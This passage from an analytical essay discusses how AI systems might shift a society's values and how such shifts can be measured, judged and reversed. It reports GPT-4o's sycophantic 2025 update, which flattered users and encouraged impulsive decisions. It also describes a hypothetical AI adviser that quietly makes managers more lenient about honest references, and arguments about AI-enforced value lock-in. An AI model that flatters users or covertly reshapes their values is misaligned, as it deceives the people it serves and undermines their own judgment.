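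Non-users may also be a poor comparison because the change has reached them through other people. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, makes this point about social media. In many trials, researchers asked people to give up social media for a few weeks and found small effects on their mental health. Some critics conclude that social media cannot have caused much of the decline in teenagers' mental health. Felton replies that the trials test the wrong change, because a person who quits alone still lives among people who have not quit, whereas the worry is about a whole generation joining.

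Felton describes several ways non-users can feel the effects: friends pass on content, moods spread from person to person, people who stay away miss out socially, and institutions adapt to the majority. Each has a counterpart in the letters example. A manager without the adviser reads letters the adviser wrote, picks up colleagues' opinions, harms her own staff by being frank, and fills in forms that assume every candidate is excellent.

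He also distinguishes quitting social media from never having joined. Someone who got into the habit of comparing herself with others during two years on social media may keep it after she deletes her account. Likewise, a manager who stops using the adviser is a poor substitute for one who never started, and managers who never started become harder to find every year.

The more the adviser's effect on values spills over to non-users, the more a comparison of users with non-users understates it. Suppose the adviser raises its users' tolerance of false references by 0.5 points on a survey scale, and non-users absorb 60% of that effect, or 0.3 points. The measured difference is then only 0.2 points. In general, if the true effect is τ and non-users absorb a share s of it, the measured difference is τ(1 − s). When s reaches 1, everyone has changed equally and the adviser seems to have had no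 effect.

Researchers could recover the true effect by dividing 0.2 by 1 − s, but to measure s they would need a group that the adviser has not reached. A difference of 0.2 would imply a true effect of 0.33 points if s were 40%, and 1 point if s were 80%. The smaller difference is also harder to detect, because finding 0.2 takes 6.25 times as many people as finding 0.5.

The errors can go in different directions. If non-users dislike the new letters and become stricter in response, the comparison exaggerates the adviser's effect on its users. If users were already 0.3 points more tolerant than non-users before the adviser arrived, the gap in the example would be 0.5, which matches the true effect only because the errors cancel out.

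Spillover varies between cases. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) compares academics who write with AI to academics who do not. When the researchers removed comparison academics who had collaborated with AI users, the estimated effects rose, as the calculation predicts. But *Directional AI Advice* reports no sign that doctors who saw chatbot-prepared patients treated their other patients differently. So spillover is not inevitable, although it is easier to look for among one doctor's patients than in a whole culture.

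Felton recommends randomly assigning whole groups, and thinks such trials could be invaluable for studying widespread access to generative AI. If entire schools or towns either get the adviser or go without, most of the influence between friends and colleagues stays inside a group, where the trial can measure it, though influence through national media still passes between groups.

The system itself can also carry influence between the groups being compared. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment on a video platform that changed what some users saw. The platform learns from everyone's viewing, so the treated users' choices could alter what the control group was recommended, and any such effect would shrink the measured difference. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan and Lin, 2023) describes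 a closely related problem, "symbiosis bias", in which two algorithms under comparison each train on data the other generated. A large test on a working recommender system confirmed that this distorts the results. Similarly, if the company trained its next adviser on letters from all managers, both halves of any trial would receive an adviser trained on letters from both.

Even if the two systems were kept entirely separate, comparing them could mislead, because people change what they ask. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, gives an example with two writing assistants. Both succeed on 90% of routine emails, but the better assistant's emails are often excellent, so its users start trusting it with harder requests. In the second round, it succeeds 72% of the time and the worse assistant 83%, although the better assistant does at least as well on every kind of request. Someone comparing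 these success rates would choose the worse assistant. Comparing managers' satisfaction with two advisers could mislead in the same way if one adviser had led its users to bring it more delicate matters.

### The experimenter inside the experiment

Kroes (2015), in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, raises another difficulty, which concerns the people running the trial rather than the people in it. In an ordinary experiment, he says, the experimenter stands outside the system, sets it up, intervenes in it and decides when to stop. Control is often imperfect, as in agricultural field trials, but it is still clear who is intervening in what.

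Kroes argues that this no longer holds for systems that combine technology, people and institutions. An electricity network includes operators, laws and billing offices as well as cables. The operators may go on strike, or ignore a protocol they find immoral, and many people inside the network try to redesign parts of it for their own purposes. Nobody controls the network from outside. The AI adviser would be a more extreme case, since the company's staff, the regulators and the researchers might all use it to draft their reports about the adviser itself.

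An insider can still make comparisons, since a coin flip is just as random if the person flipping it uses the adviser. But the insider usually lacks the authority to keep part of the society unchanged for long enough to compare. Kroes mentions "design experiments" as an alternative, in which practitioners keep adjusting an intervention and nobody has full control. He doubts whether these are experiments at all, because if the system changes throughout, it is unclear which version of it anyone has learned about.

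Measuring instruments can also change along with what they measure. Yakura and colleagues noticed that "um" became more common in YouTube transcripts from about May 2020. They concluded that YouTube had probably changed its transcription software, so they transcribed all their recordings again with a single fixed program. Researchers can't hold their own moral judgment constant in the same way.

### Looking for a bend in the trend

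Without a control group, researchers can still test whether a trend changed when an AI system did. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) tried this in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, alongside a formal model and simulations of the feedback loop. Their data came from WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models through an independent website over about a year. They tested whether users' messages became less diverse, which they treat as an early sign of lock-in.

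The researchers used a language model to list the concepts in the conversations, about 5.4 million, and arranged them in a tree with specific concepts as the leaves and broader groups higher up. To measure the diversity of a set of messages, they considered random pairs of its concepts and found the smallest branch containing each pair. Two prayers would share a small branch, but the smallest branch containing both a prayer and a tax rate might be the whole tree. Averaging over pairs gives a score from 0, if all the concepts are identical, to 1, if they are all unrelated. The main analysis used only the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

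The diversity of these value-related concepts fell over the year in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5, and both trends were statistically significant. When Qiu and colleagues counted all concepts, diversity fell for both models. They suggest that some specialised work may have moved from one model to the other, but say this would not explain such a large difference in value-related concepts. They also think people may have learned to use the models in more varied ways, which would increase diversity.

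The study used a regression kink design to isolate the effect of the models. This design fits one curve to the data before a certain date and another to the data after it, then tests whether the slope changes abruptly where they meet. The earlier trend takes the place of a control group. Most other influences, such as a growing audience, change gradually and should not cause an abrupt change in slope on a particular day. The dates used were those on which the website replaced one version of a model with a newer one, usually some time after OpenAI had released the newer version.

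The slope decreased at the one such switch with available GPT-4 data and at both of the GPT-3.5 switches studied. This is compatible with the overall rise, since a curve can keep rising at a slower rate. But at the later GPT-3.5 switch, none of the three alternative measures of value-related diversity showed a significant change, and for one of them the estimated change was upwards.

The bends might also have appeared because different people were using the site after each switch. So Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users individually, controlling for language, time and several other factors. In all six versions of this analysis, diversity was lower after more updates, but only two results were statistically significant. On the main measure, which covered 181 users, the p-value was 0.07. The six versions use overlapping data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement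 among six separate studies would be.

Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage because other events over time can produce a false kink, and they say they are not certain why diversity dropped. A more specific reason for doubt is that a new version answers differently, so people's follow-up questions may change the same day without any change in their values, much as the requests change in Li's example. The tree also records subjects, not opinions, so two people who ask about abortion from opposite sides contribute the same concept. Even a genuine effect of the new version would not show that this version had learned from people its predecessor had influenced, as the feedback loop requires.

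A randomized study could settle some of this. Qiu and colleagues propose a browser extension that changes a chatbot's answers for some users and not others, and they note that AI companies could run such tests on a much larger scale.

### A comparison made of other words

Yakura and colleagues built the missing comparison. They studied words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, of which the best known is "delve". They identified these words by having OpenAI's models rewrite human texts and counting what changed. They looked for the words in 737,083 hours of podcasts, keeping only episodes that sounded unscripted, because a favoured word in writing may come straight from the software, while a person who says it in conversation has adopted it.

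No group of English speakers was clearly out of ChatGPT's reach, so Yakura and colleagues used other words as the comparison. For "delve", they took a weighted mixture of words whose combined popularity had followed the same path until ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This mixture, called a synthetic control, estimates how popular "delve" would have been without ChatGPT. They chose words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, and excluded close synonyms because ChatGPT is most likely to have affected those too.

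Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in science and technology podcasts about 44% more often than the synthetic control predicted, with a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 63%. It rose by about 32% in education podcasts, just short of significance, and by about 31% in business podcasts, but did not rise in sport podcasts. To check the timing, the researchers repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had been released on each of 28 earlier dates, and found no comparable rise in the words it favours. "Delve" later fell below its expected level, after the public came to see it as a mark of AI writing and OpenAI's newer models stopped favouring it. Other favoured words, such as "boast" and "meticulous", remained more common than expected.

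The comparison is still imperfect, because ChatGPT may have affected the use of every word a little. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a gap between favoured and neutral words would show ChatGPT's preferences passing into speech.

They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" rather than "cup". When participants later described new pictures aloud, they used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other synonym 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words. The experiment shows that a chatbot can change which words people say, though it tested them only minutes later. The podcasts suggest that something similar happened across a large population over many months. Felton recommends combining imperfect sources of evidence in this way when they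 have different weaknesses.

Changes in values are much harder to trace than changes in vocabulary. Researchers can count words in old recordings, but they cannot go back and ask the speakers of 2019 what they thought about references. Little besides ChatGPT was making people say "delve", whereas an AI system that encourages leniency is one influence among many, including films, friends and employment lawyers. English has thousands of words that ChatGPT barely affects, but people hold far fewer values, and these depend on one another. Someone who becomes more relaxed about honesty may also come to think differently about loyalty and fairness, so neither could safely serve as the comparison. A value can even change while the words for it stay the same, as when people go on praising "honest" references but expect less of them.

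The nearest equivalent for values would be a record of conduct. Employers' files contain old references, and researchers could count how often the letters mention a fault before and after the adviser was released. But the adviser would have written many of the later letters, so the count would partly measure the software. What managers say about former employees by phone would be better evidence, for the same reason that unscripted podcasts are. Few employers record those calls, and someone would have to start recording them before the adviser's release.

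## Who judges the result when the trial changes the judges?

Suppose employers had recorded those phone calls, and the recordings showed that managers now mention a former employee's failings half as often as before. Someone would still have to judge whether that is an improvement. This is usually easy in a drug trial, because a drug can lower a patient's blood pressure without changing what doctors count as high blood pressure. But a change in values can also change what people count as success, so their later approval may show only that their values changed.

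### Two groups of judges and four ratings

In a hypothetical survey, people who still hold the old values and people who hold the new ones rate both life with frank references and life with lenient ones from 0 to 10.

| Who is judging | Life with frank references | Life with lenient references |
|---|---|---|
| People with the old values | 7 | 4 |
| People with the new values | 5 | 8 |

Each group prefers its own arrangement by three points, so voters would reject the change before it happened and choose to keep it afterwards.

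The approval of people with the new values is weak evidence that the change was good, because they might have approved of whatever the adviser taught them. Suppose people come to approve of 90% of the good value changes that take hold and 80% of the bad ones. If someone thought a change was equally likely to be good or bad, learning that people approve of it should raise their estimate of the chance that it was good from 50% to only 53%.

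But people with the old values can't be the final judges either, or no society could revise its values. Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, the opening argument of a series on value change, adds that some change in people's values is unavoidable, because their minds are limited and they can't already have a view about every new situation they meet.

An ordinary before-and-after survey compares ratings of different arrangements by people with different values. People with the old values give the old arrangement a 7, and people with the new values give the new one an 8. The apparent one-point gain may arise simply because people with the new values give higher marks. If they rated both arrangements two points lower, they would still prefer lenient references by three points, but the survey would show a fall from 7 to 6.

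The survey also fills in only two of the four ratings. A comparison group can supply a third, the 4, because its members still hold the old values and can apply them to the new letters. This is a second use for the group, besides helping researchers estimate the effect of the change. Writing the old standard down would not replace the group, because "references must be honest" could stay in the rule book while people with the new values decided what counts as honest. The group's verdict doesn't show that the old values were right, but without it a society might not notice that the result was open to disagreement.

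### Asking people to rate the past again

Medicine has a similar problem when the outcome is a patient's own rating. Suppose a patient rates her quality of life at 6 before treatment and at 6 afterwards. The treatment may have done nothing, or it may have helped while her illness changed what she means by a 6. Quality-of-life researchers call a change in a patient's internal standard a response shift. The points on the scale may now mean something different to her, she may now care more about friends than about work, or her idea of a good life may have changed.

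The then-test is one way to detect a response shift. After the treatment, researchers ask the patient to rate her earlier state again, this time by her present standard. If she now says that she was a 4, she has improved by two points on that standard. The estimated response shift is the two-point difference between her original rating of the earlier state and her new one.

The then-test has known biases. Patients may misremember how they felt, or work it out from how they feel now and how much they think the treatment should have helped. Someone who has been through a gruelling treatment also has a motive to remember the time before it as worse than it was. Any of these can change the second rating just as a real response shift would, so researchers cannot distinguish these biases from a response shift using the then-test alone.

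In the references example, a then-test would supply the remaining rating, the 5. This would help if people with the new values were only using the scale more generously, since they would now be giving both ratings on the same scale. But it would not show whether their new values were better, because it takes the present standard for granted. Memory could also be a worse problem here than in medicine, because a manager who is unsure what references used to be like may well ask the adviser.

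### Values that only experience can teach

People with the old values have never lived with the new arrangement, which weakens them as judges in a different way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people what something is like, which they could not have learned otherwise, and also changes things like their core preferences. Her main example is becoming a parent. Paul (2019) also imagines an invitation from Dracula to become a vampire, which nobody can make an informed choice about because only vampires know what it is like. On this view, people lack the relevant experience before the change and no longer have their old values after it.

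One reply is that people can rely on the testimony of others. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience they can't describe. It seems perfectly rational to look. But if looking also changed what people counted as a good experience, their unanimous praise would be much weaker evidence.

Other critics say that people can learn a lot from similar experiences and from imagination. This seems right about references. Most managers have told a kind lie and can imagine an office where people tell more of them, so they can predict what working there would be like much better than someone considering life as a vampire can predict that life.

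Paul's discussion of love may be closer to how an AI adviser would work. Neither having coffee with someone nor the dinner that follows is transformative, but after several decades together people may find they have changed in ways they could not have imagined. If an adviser changed its users this gradually, there might be no obvious moment to stop and consult people with the old values.

Derek Parfit's example of a young Russian socialist shows how someone might prepare for this. The young man will inherit a fortune and fears that it will make him lose his ideals. He tells his wife that if he does lose them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. His wife, who remembers his earlier values, can then judge him by them, much as a comparison group can judge a society that has changed. But his instruction makes no exception for an older self who has found good reasons to change his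 mind.

### Weighing old values against new ones

If neither set of values should decide alone, perhaps both should count. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, and proposes that the person choose by a weighted average of those selves' values. If self i gives an outcome the value Uᵢ and has weight αᵢ, the outcome's overall value is the sum of αᵢUᵢ across all selves, where the weights add up to 1. In an Open for Debate piece of the same title (2021), he explains that future selves deserve some weight because the decision affects them, and that past selves may deserve some if they made sacrifices. He leaves the exact weights open.

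Pettigrew rejects the common argument "I'll be glad I did it, so I'll do it" because each self rates only the outcome that the choice would bring about. In one of his examples, a cafeteria offers two menus. The first comes with a pill that makes diners love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and they get the sorbet. The second comes with a pill that makes them hate both, though they hate the ice cream slightly less, and they get the ice cream. Diners will wish they had ice cream if they choose the first menu and be glad they got it if they choose the second, but the first menu is clearly better.

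We can apply the rule to the table by treating a society as a succession of selves. If the country keeps frank references, people hold the old values throughout and rate life at 7. If it adopts lenient ones, and α is the weight of the old values, the result is worth 4α + 8(1 − α), or 8 − 4α. That is more than 7 only if α is below a quarter. The 5 does not enter the calculation, so it doesn't matter how much people with the new values would dislike going back. If people with the new values gave ratings two points lower, the change would be worth 6 − 2α, which is less than 7 whatever the weight.

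Pettigrew also gives a future self less weight the further its values are from the present ones. In his example, Fernando can bind himself now to giving a tenth of his pension to charity, although he expects to want the money for his children once he retires. Fernando should still sign up, however strongly his retired self wants to keep the money, because a more extreme future self counts for less. Without a discount like this, an AI system could justify almost any norm by making people delighted with it. But the discount also counts against real improvements that move people's values far enough from where they started.

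Paul objects that Pettigrew's proposal treats people's future selves as strangers and assumes that ratings by different selves are comparable. The objection about strangers has less force for a society, whose later members are partly different people anyway. The objection about comparing ratings is more serious, because the verdict on lenient references depended on whether an 8 from one group means more than a 7 from the other, and nobody knows how to establish that.

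### Judging how people changed

Perhaps it would be easier to judge how people came by their new values. Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, takes his title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He calls preferences that adjust to what is available adaptive preferences. Employers who can no longer get a frank reference may similarly decide that they never wanted one. In the title chapter, Elster asks why a society should aim to satisfy people's wants if the process that shaped those wants has pre-empted the choice. Richard Holton points out in his preface to the 2016 edition that if preferences adapted without limit, any policy would satisfy people, so their satisfaction could not help anyone choose between policies.

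The economist Amartya Sen refuses to measure wellbeing by happiness because people in terrible circumstances can learn to be pleased with little, as LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains. But Khader's *Adaptive preferences* warns of the opposite danger. If researchers define adaptive preferences as failures of autonomy, they are likely to discount what deprived people themselves think. Similarly, people with the old values could dismiss anyone who disagreed by saying that the adviser had manipulated that person.

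Adaptation can even make judgments of progress more consistent. Von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, argues that if preferences are adaptive, a series of steps that each count as an improvement cannot lead back to where it began. If each group in the table had instead preferred the other's arrangement, the country could have switched back and forth for ever, and people could have judged every switch an improvement. But consistent judgments do not show that the country has settled on the better arrangement, and in the references example nobody chose the change.

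Elster does not object to every adaptive preference. A Stoic or a Buddhist may deliberately learn to want only what is available, whereas the fox's desires change without his noticing. According to *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (2011), the fox's preference is flawed because he is necessarily unaware of the influence on him, so he hasn't decided on the preference for himself.

Ammann's series then separates legitimate from illegitimate value change. Agnes Callard's account of aspiration, which Ammann discusses, is a plausible model of the legitimate kind. People who aspire to courage work towards it before they fully understand what is good about it, and so guide themselves to the new value. Pettigrew describes a similar case, Giang, who is very serious, would like to value frivolity a little more, and could come to do so by spending time with a friend who has the balance right. A manager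 who thinks she is too harsh and asks the adviser to help her become kinder resembles Giang, while one who accepts the adviser's drafts without noticing any change in himself is more like the fox.

Many people would probably not notice that an AI had influenced their views, as most participants in the autocomplete experiments did not. Researchers could tell people about the influence and ask whether they still endorsed their new views. But warnings did not stop participants' views from shifting in those experiments, and people who say yes may do so because of the influence.

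A good process does not guarantee a good result either. People can reason freely and still adopt a worse norm. They can also acquire good values without reasoning, as children often do when they learn honesty from their parents before they can understand the reasons for it. Views about what counts as fair influence can also change, and people who grew up with the adviser may regard its suggestions as no different from a friend's advice. Still, researchers can record a process as it happens, including what the system suggested and whether users saw any alternatives. And people who disagree about lenient references may well agree that nobody should be persuaded in secret.

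### Did the trial solve the original problem?

A follower of Dewey would reply that the judges only need to say whether the trial solved the problem that led to it, not choose between two whole sets of values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Dewey explains that people always hold some values fixed while they deliberate, but can examine those values on another occasion.

Dewey's method also allows for people who expect their values to change. In one of the entry's examples, a man who usually cares more about price and durability than about style is buying a suit for job interviews. He will probably care more about style once he has a better-paid job, so he may buy the stylish suit now so that he will still like it later.

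Dewey's test works well if both groups can recognise a solution. Suppose employers were dismissing 20% of new employees within a year because they hired poorly. One trade then adopts the rule that a reference may leave out failings but never deny them, and its dismissals fall to 12%. If dismissals fell because employers were choosing more suitable people, everyone can agree that the rule helped.

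But dismissals might have fallen because employers stopped minding carelessness. They may now believe that a decent firm makes room for someone who loses a client's papers, and that the real problem was harsh references. Ammann distinguishes replacing a value from refining it. In her example of refinement, Clara first thinks that honesty means not knowingly saying false things, and later extends it to other kinds of deception. These employers could say they too have refined their idea of honesty, though people with the old values would say the employers had replaced it.

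Dewey accepts that people may redescribe their problem during an inquiry. A doctor, for example, may change a diagnosis because the treatment has failed, but the patient is still ill under the new diagnosis. The employers' new description, by contrast, makes their trial look like a success, which is a good reason to be suspicious of it.

Experimentalists can look for people who still complain about the original problem, such as clients whose papers go missing. Anyone who redescribes the problem should have to show that these complaints have stopped or explain why they no longer matter, and sometimes there will be a good explanation.

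The hardest case is one in which nobody has a complaint. Employers hire as well as before and clients' papers are safe, but people routinely vouch for one another in terms they know to be false. Only people with the old values think something has been lost. A Deweyan could say that their objection no longer has any practical point. A critic could answer that the test will always miss the loss of a value once people have stopped caring about it.

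The Deweyan can still compare one value with another, for example by asking whether lenient references are fair to rival applicants. But this check assumes that people's idea of fairness has stayed roughly the same. If the adviser has also changed that idea, lenient references may pass the check only because both values changed together.

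## Can a society-wide change in values be undone?

If a country decided that its lenient references were a mistake, switching off the AI adviser would not be enough to end them, because managers would still write with the habits and opinions they had formed over eight years.

People may call such a change irreversible for any of four reasons. First, some of its effects may be permanent. An honest applicant who lost a job to someone with a false reference, and spent eight years in a worse job, cannot get those years back. Second, undoing the change may do too much harm, as when a manager ruins her employee's chances by returning to frank references while other managers do not. Third, undoing it may take generations, because older people keep the outlook they formed when young and pass some of it on to their children. Fourth, people may be able to undo it quickly and easily but no longer want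 to, because they have come to approve of it.

Only effects like the lost years are strictly irreversible. A change that is too hard for one manager to reverse might be easy to reverse if every firm acted together, and a change that takes forty years to undo may be tolerable if it does little harm in the meantime. If nobody wants to go back, the change may be a success or a case of lock-in, and people's approval alone isn't enough to tell which.

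### Withdrawing a model and undoing its effects

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the update made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on April 24 and finished on April 25. By April 27, staff could see the problem, and late that night they changed the model's standing instructions. On April 28, they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted less than a week, at a time when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

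Each change in OpenAI's update had seemed beneficial when tested on its own, and the small group of users who tried the update before launch liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reaction and launched it, a decision it later called wrong. The company could correct the mistake because it still had the old version and because people still recognised flattery as a fault.

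Restoring the old model on April 29 did not undo any actions users may have taken on the newer model's encouragement, such as resigning from a job or breaking with a relative. OpenAI's two statements included no measurements of whether users' views had shifted or later shifted back. A few days is probably too short to change many people's values, and the persuasion experiments suggest that most of any shift would have faded within a year.

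People used GPT-4o itself for much longer. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, counts 451 days from its release in May 2024 to August 7, 2025, when GPT-5 replaced it as the default. OpenAI removed GPT-4o for most users at the same time. Protests began within hours under the hashtag #keep4o, and the company brought the model back for paying customers within days. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days that August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. But the posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag are not typical users.

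On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13 because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). Business and education customers could keep using it in their custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3. OpenAI said it had restored the model the previous August because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth, and that their feedback had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. These users had acquired a taste through GPT-4o, or perhaps discovered one they already had, and OpenAI built later models partly to satisfy it, so some of GPT-4o's influence remained after it left ChatGPT.

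The dispute was mostly about a product, and the posts do not show that GPT-4o changed anyone's view of right and wrong. But one user quoted by Lai called choosing whom to talk to a basic right, and if many people came to agree, that might be a small case of value emergence. The protests also show how using a model can lead people to oppose its withdrawal. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to resist its retirement. According to research that Lai describes, some users of the companion app Soulmate tried to recreate their companion on another service when the app closed.

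OpenAI could at least retire GPT-4o because the model ran on servers under its control. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone who has downloaded them can keep using the model, and nobody can recall every copy.

### Why control may come too late

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a general problem with controlling technology. In van de Poel's summary of this "control dilemma", people can change a technology and its place in society early on, but they don't yet know its social effects. Later the effects may be clear, but the technology is so entrenched that the bad ones are hard to overcome. One new instruction from the company could have kept the adviser's letters frank in its first month, but nobody had a reason to give it. Eight years later there is a reason, but by then employers, managers and applicants all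 expect glowing letters.

A shift in a country's idea of honesty might take years to notice, whereas people could notice GPT-4o's flattery in a few conversations. The GPT-4o rollback is therefore weak evidence against the dilemma, even though OpenAI changed a hugely popular product within days.

Collingridge's remedy was to keep technologies flexible. Jan Peter Bergen, a philosopher of technology, makes this requirement more exact in *Reversible Experiments* (2015). He argues that a technology under trial should be reversible, because an experimenter may learn that the experiment is no longer responsible or desirable and has to be able to respond. This requires, first, that people can stop developing and using the technology and, second, that they can undo its undesirable results. OpenAI met the first condition in April 2025, but nobody knows how far it met the second.

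Bergen applies his conditions to burying nuclear waste deep underground and concludes that it meets neither. Governments and industry have committed so heavily to burial that switching to another solution would be difficult. Burial also contains the waste without making it harmless, and would make the waste harder to treat if someone later discovered how. Official plans allow for retrieval, perhaps for up to a century after the first waste goes in, but retrieval gets harder as workers seal the tunnels. Bergen cites a critic, Barthe, who finds this odd because the chance that someone will need to retrieve the waste, or will know what to do with it, grows with time. Knowledge of how to write and read frank references might similarly disappear just as people begin to want it back.

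He explains entrenchment as a build-up of "micro-irreversibilities", each of which takes effort or money to undo. Some are material, such as a reactor or a test site, some are institutional, such as a regulation, and some are symbolic, such as a value. Micro-irreversibilities are harder to undo when they depend on one another. In the references example, firms may have bought software that rejects applicants without a glowing letter, a professional body may have written leniency into its code of conduct, and managers may believe that frankness is cruel. A firm that changed only its software would still have managers who refused to write frank references.

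Strict reversibility is too much to ask of anything that affects people's lives, since even a successful medical trial takes time its participants cannot get back. Bergen says his conditions describe ideal reversibility, and for nuclear waste he asks whether an authority could *reasonably* switch to something else. Van de Poel is even more permissive and accepts compensation for irreversible harm. Compensation may work for an applicant who lost a job, but it is harder to see whom to compensate for a lost value, or with what, if the people who lost it no longer feel that anything is missing.

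### How long attitudes last

Germany provides some of the best evidence on how quickly a population's attitudes change back. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, treated the country's division after the Second World War as a natural experiment. They used West Germans as the comparison group because both regions had the same political and economic system before 1945 and again after reunification in 1990, but only the East lived under communism in between.

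The researchers used a household survey that asked in 1997 and 2002 who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people needing care. The five possible answers ran from "only the state" to "only private forces", and the researchers counted the two most favourable to the state as support for state provision. They had about 11,400 yearly responses from the West German sample and 7,000 from the East German. They classified people by where they had lived before reunification, even if they had since moved, and adjusted for age, education, occupation, household income and several other factors.

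East Germans were more likely than West Germans to want the state to provide security, especially older East Germans, who had lived under communism for longer. About a third of the difference arose because the East was poorer and gained from redistribution, according to *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* (2006), NBER's summary of a study by Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln. The gap was narrowing, and they calculated that at a constant rate it would almost disappear in about 20 to 40 years. They attributed about a third of the narrowing to older people dying and younger ones reaching adulthood, and the rest to individuals changing their views, so a society's attitudes can move back before a whole generation has died.

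Estimates of when a gap will close depend heavily on the assumption of a constant rate. Suppose a gap of 20 percentage points shrinks to 16 in five years. If it keeps losing 4 points every five years, it will be gone 25 years after the start. If it instead loses a fifth of what remains every five years, it will still be about 6.6 points after 25 years. Later data suggest that the German gap is closing more slowly than a constant rate would predict. Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln (2023), in *Good Bye Lenin Revisited*, found that the gap still existed 27 years after reunification and that convergence had slowed significantly. Even young East Germans were more favourable to the state, which the researchers attribute to attitudes passing from one generation to the next.

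It is less certain how much of the gap communism caused. In *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020) show that the areas on either side of the later border already differed on many social and economic measures before the Second World War. The war and the occupying forces then affected the two sides differently. A fifth of the East's population also fled to the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who left were not typical of those who stayed. West Germans are therefore an imperfect comparison group for East Germans.

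Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln had anticipated parts of this critique. They found that average incomes in the two regions were almost identical before the war, and that voting in 1898 suggested, if anything, more support for state intervention in the West. They also argued that if migration alone explained the gap, it would not narrow as the same people grew older. This is a good argument, but migration could still explain part of the gap. If the regions already differed before 1945, some of today's gap may be unrelated to communism and might remain after communism's effects had gone. The critique is weaker against the finding that the gap has closed slowly.

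In some ways Germany was an easy case for reversing a change in values. Reunification replaced the East's institutions almost at once and joined its people to a much larger population with different views. If every country had adopted the AI adviser, no such population would exist. On the other hand, the East German state controlled schools and the press for four decades, and the stronger effect on older people suggests that shorter exposure has a weaker lasting effect.

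Other deeply rooted norms have collapsed within a generation. In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996), the political scientist Gerry Mackie examines the Chinese custom of binding girls' feet, which had lasted about a thousand years. In one rural district south of Beijing, the share of girls with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to almost none in 1919. Mackie argues that the marriage market had trapped many families, because a daughter with natural feet would struggle to find a husband while everyone else's daughters had bound ones. Reformers got families to pledge together that they would neither bind their daughters' feet nor let their sons marry women with bound feet. They also told people that the rest of the world did not bind feet, so comparison cases helped end the custom.

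Employers who wanted to restore frank references could make a similar pledge, to write honestly and not to penalise applicants whose letters mentioned a fault. Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates dispute how much the campaigns against footbinding achieved. They argue that footbinding kept girls sitting at home doing handwork, and that it declined as factory-made cloth made that work less valuable. Whichever explanation is right, the norm disappeared quickly, but the women whose feet had been bound as children never regained their natural feet.

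### Could AI make values last far longer?

Historical cases may be a poor guide if AI removes the causes that have brought down entrenched values. Rulers who tried to make their society's values permanent died, lost power to rivals, or had successors who disagreed with them. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that advanced AI could make entrenched values last far longer, partly because software does not age and people can copy it indefinitely.

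Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman set out the argument in more detail in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022). They assume that people build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do intellectual work at least as well as humans, and that it reliably pursues the goals they give it. An institution could then store a detailed record of its values, or even AI systems that understood them, in many places and correct any copying errors. It could staff itself with AI systems and check them against the originals to keep new generations from bringing in new ideas. If it also had unchallenged economic and military power, it could suppress rebellion and prepare for most disasters. They conclude that such an institution could probably pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They argue that this would become technically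 feasible, without predicting that it will happen.

MacAskill restated the case in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) to answer people who expect the effects of present choices to fade. He thinks there is a reasonable chance that events within our lifetimes will permanently affect how well the future goes. The possible causes he considers include AI-enforced institutions, people who live indefinitely, and the power to design the preferences of new beings.

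One objection is that a perfect copy of a rule does not settle what the rule means. "References must be honest" does not address cases its writers never imagined, and interpretations could drift over time. Finnveden and his colleagues would consult the stored systems about new cases, which helps only if those systems interpret the values as their makers would have wanted. Nobody has shown how to guarantee this kind of AI alignment. Another objection is that power may remain divided. Competing states and companies may have to change their values to keep up, and several of them would have to agree before anyone could enforce a single set worldwide. People in power might also choose to leave room for later revision.

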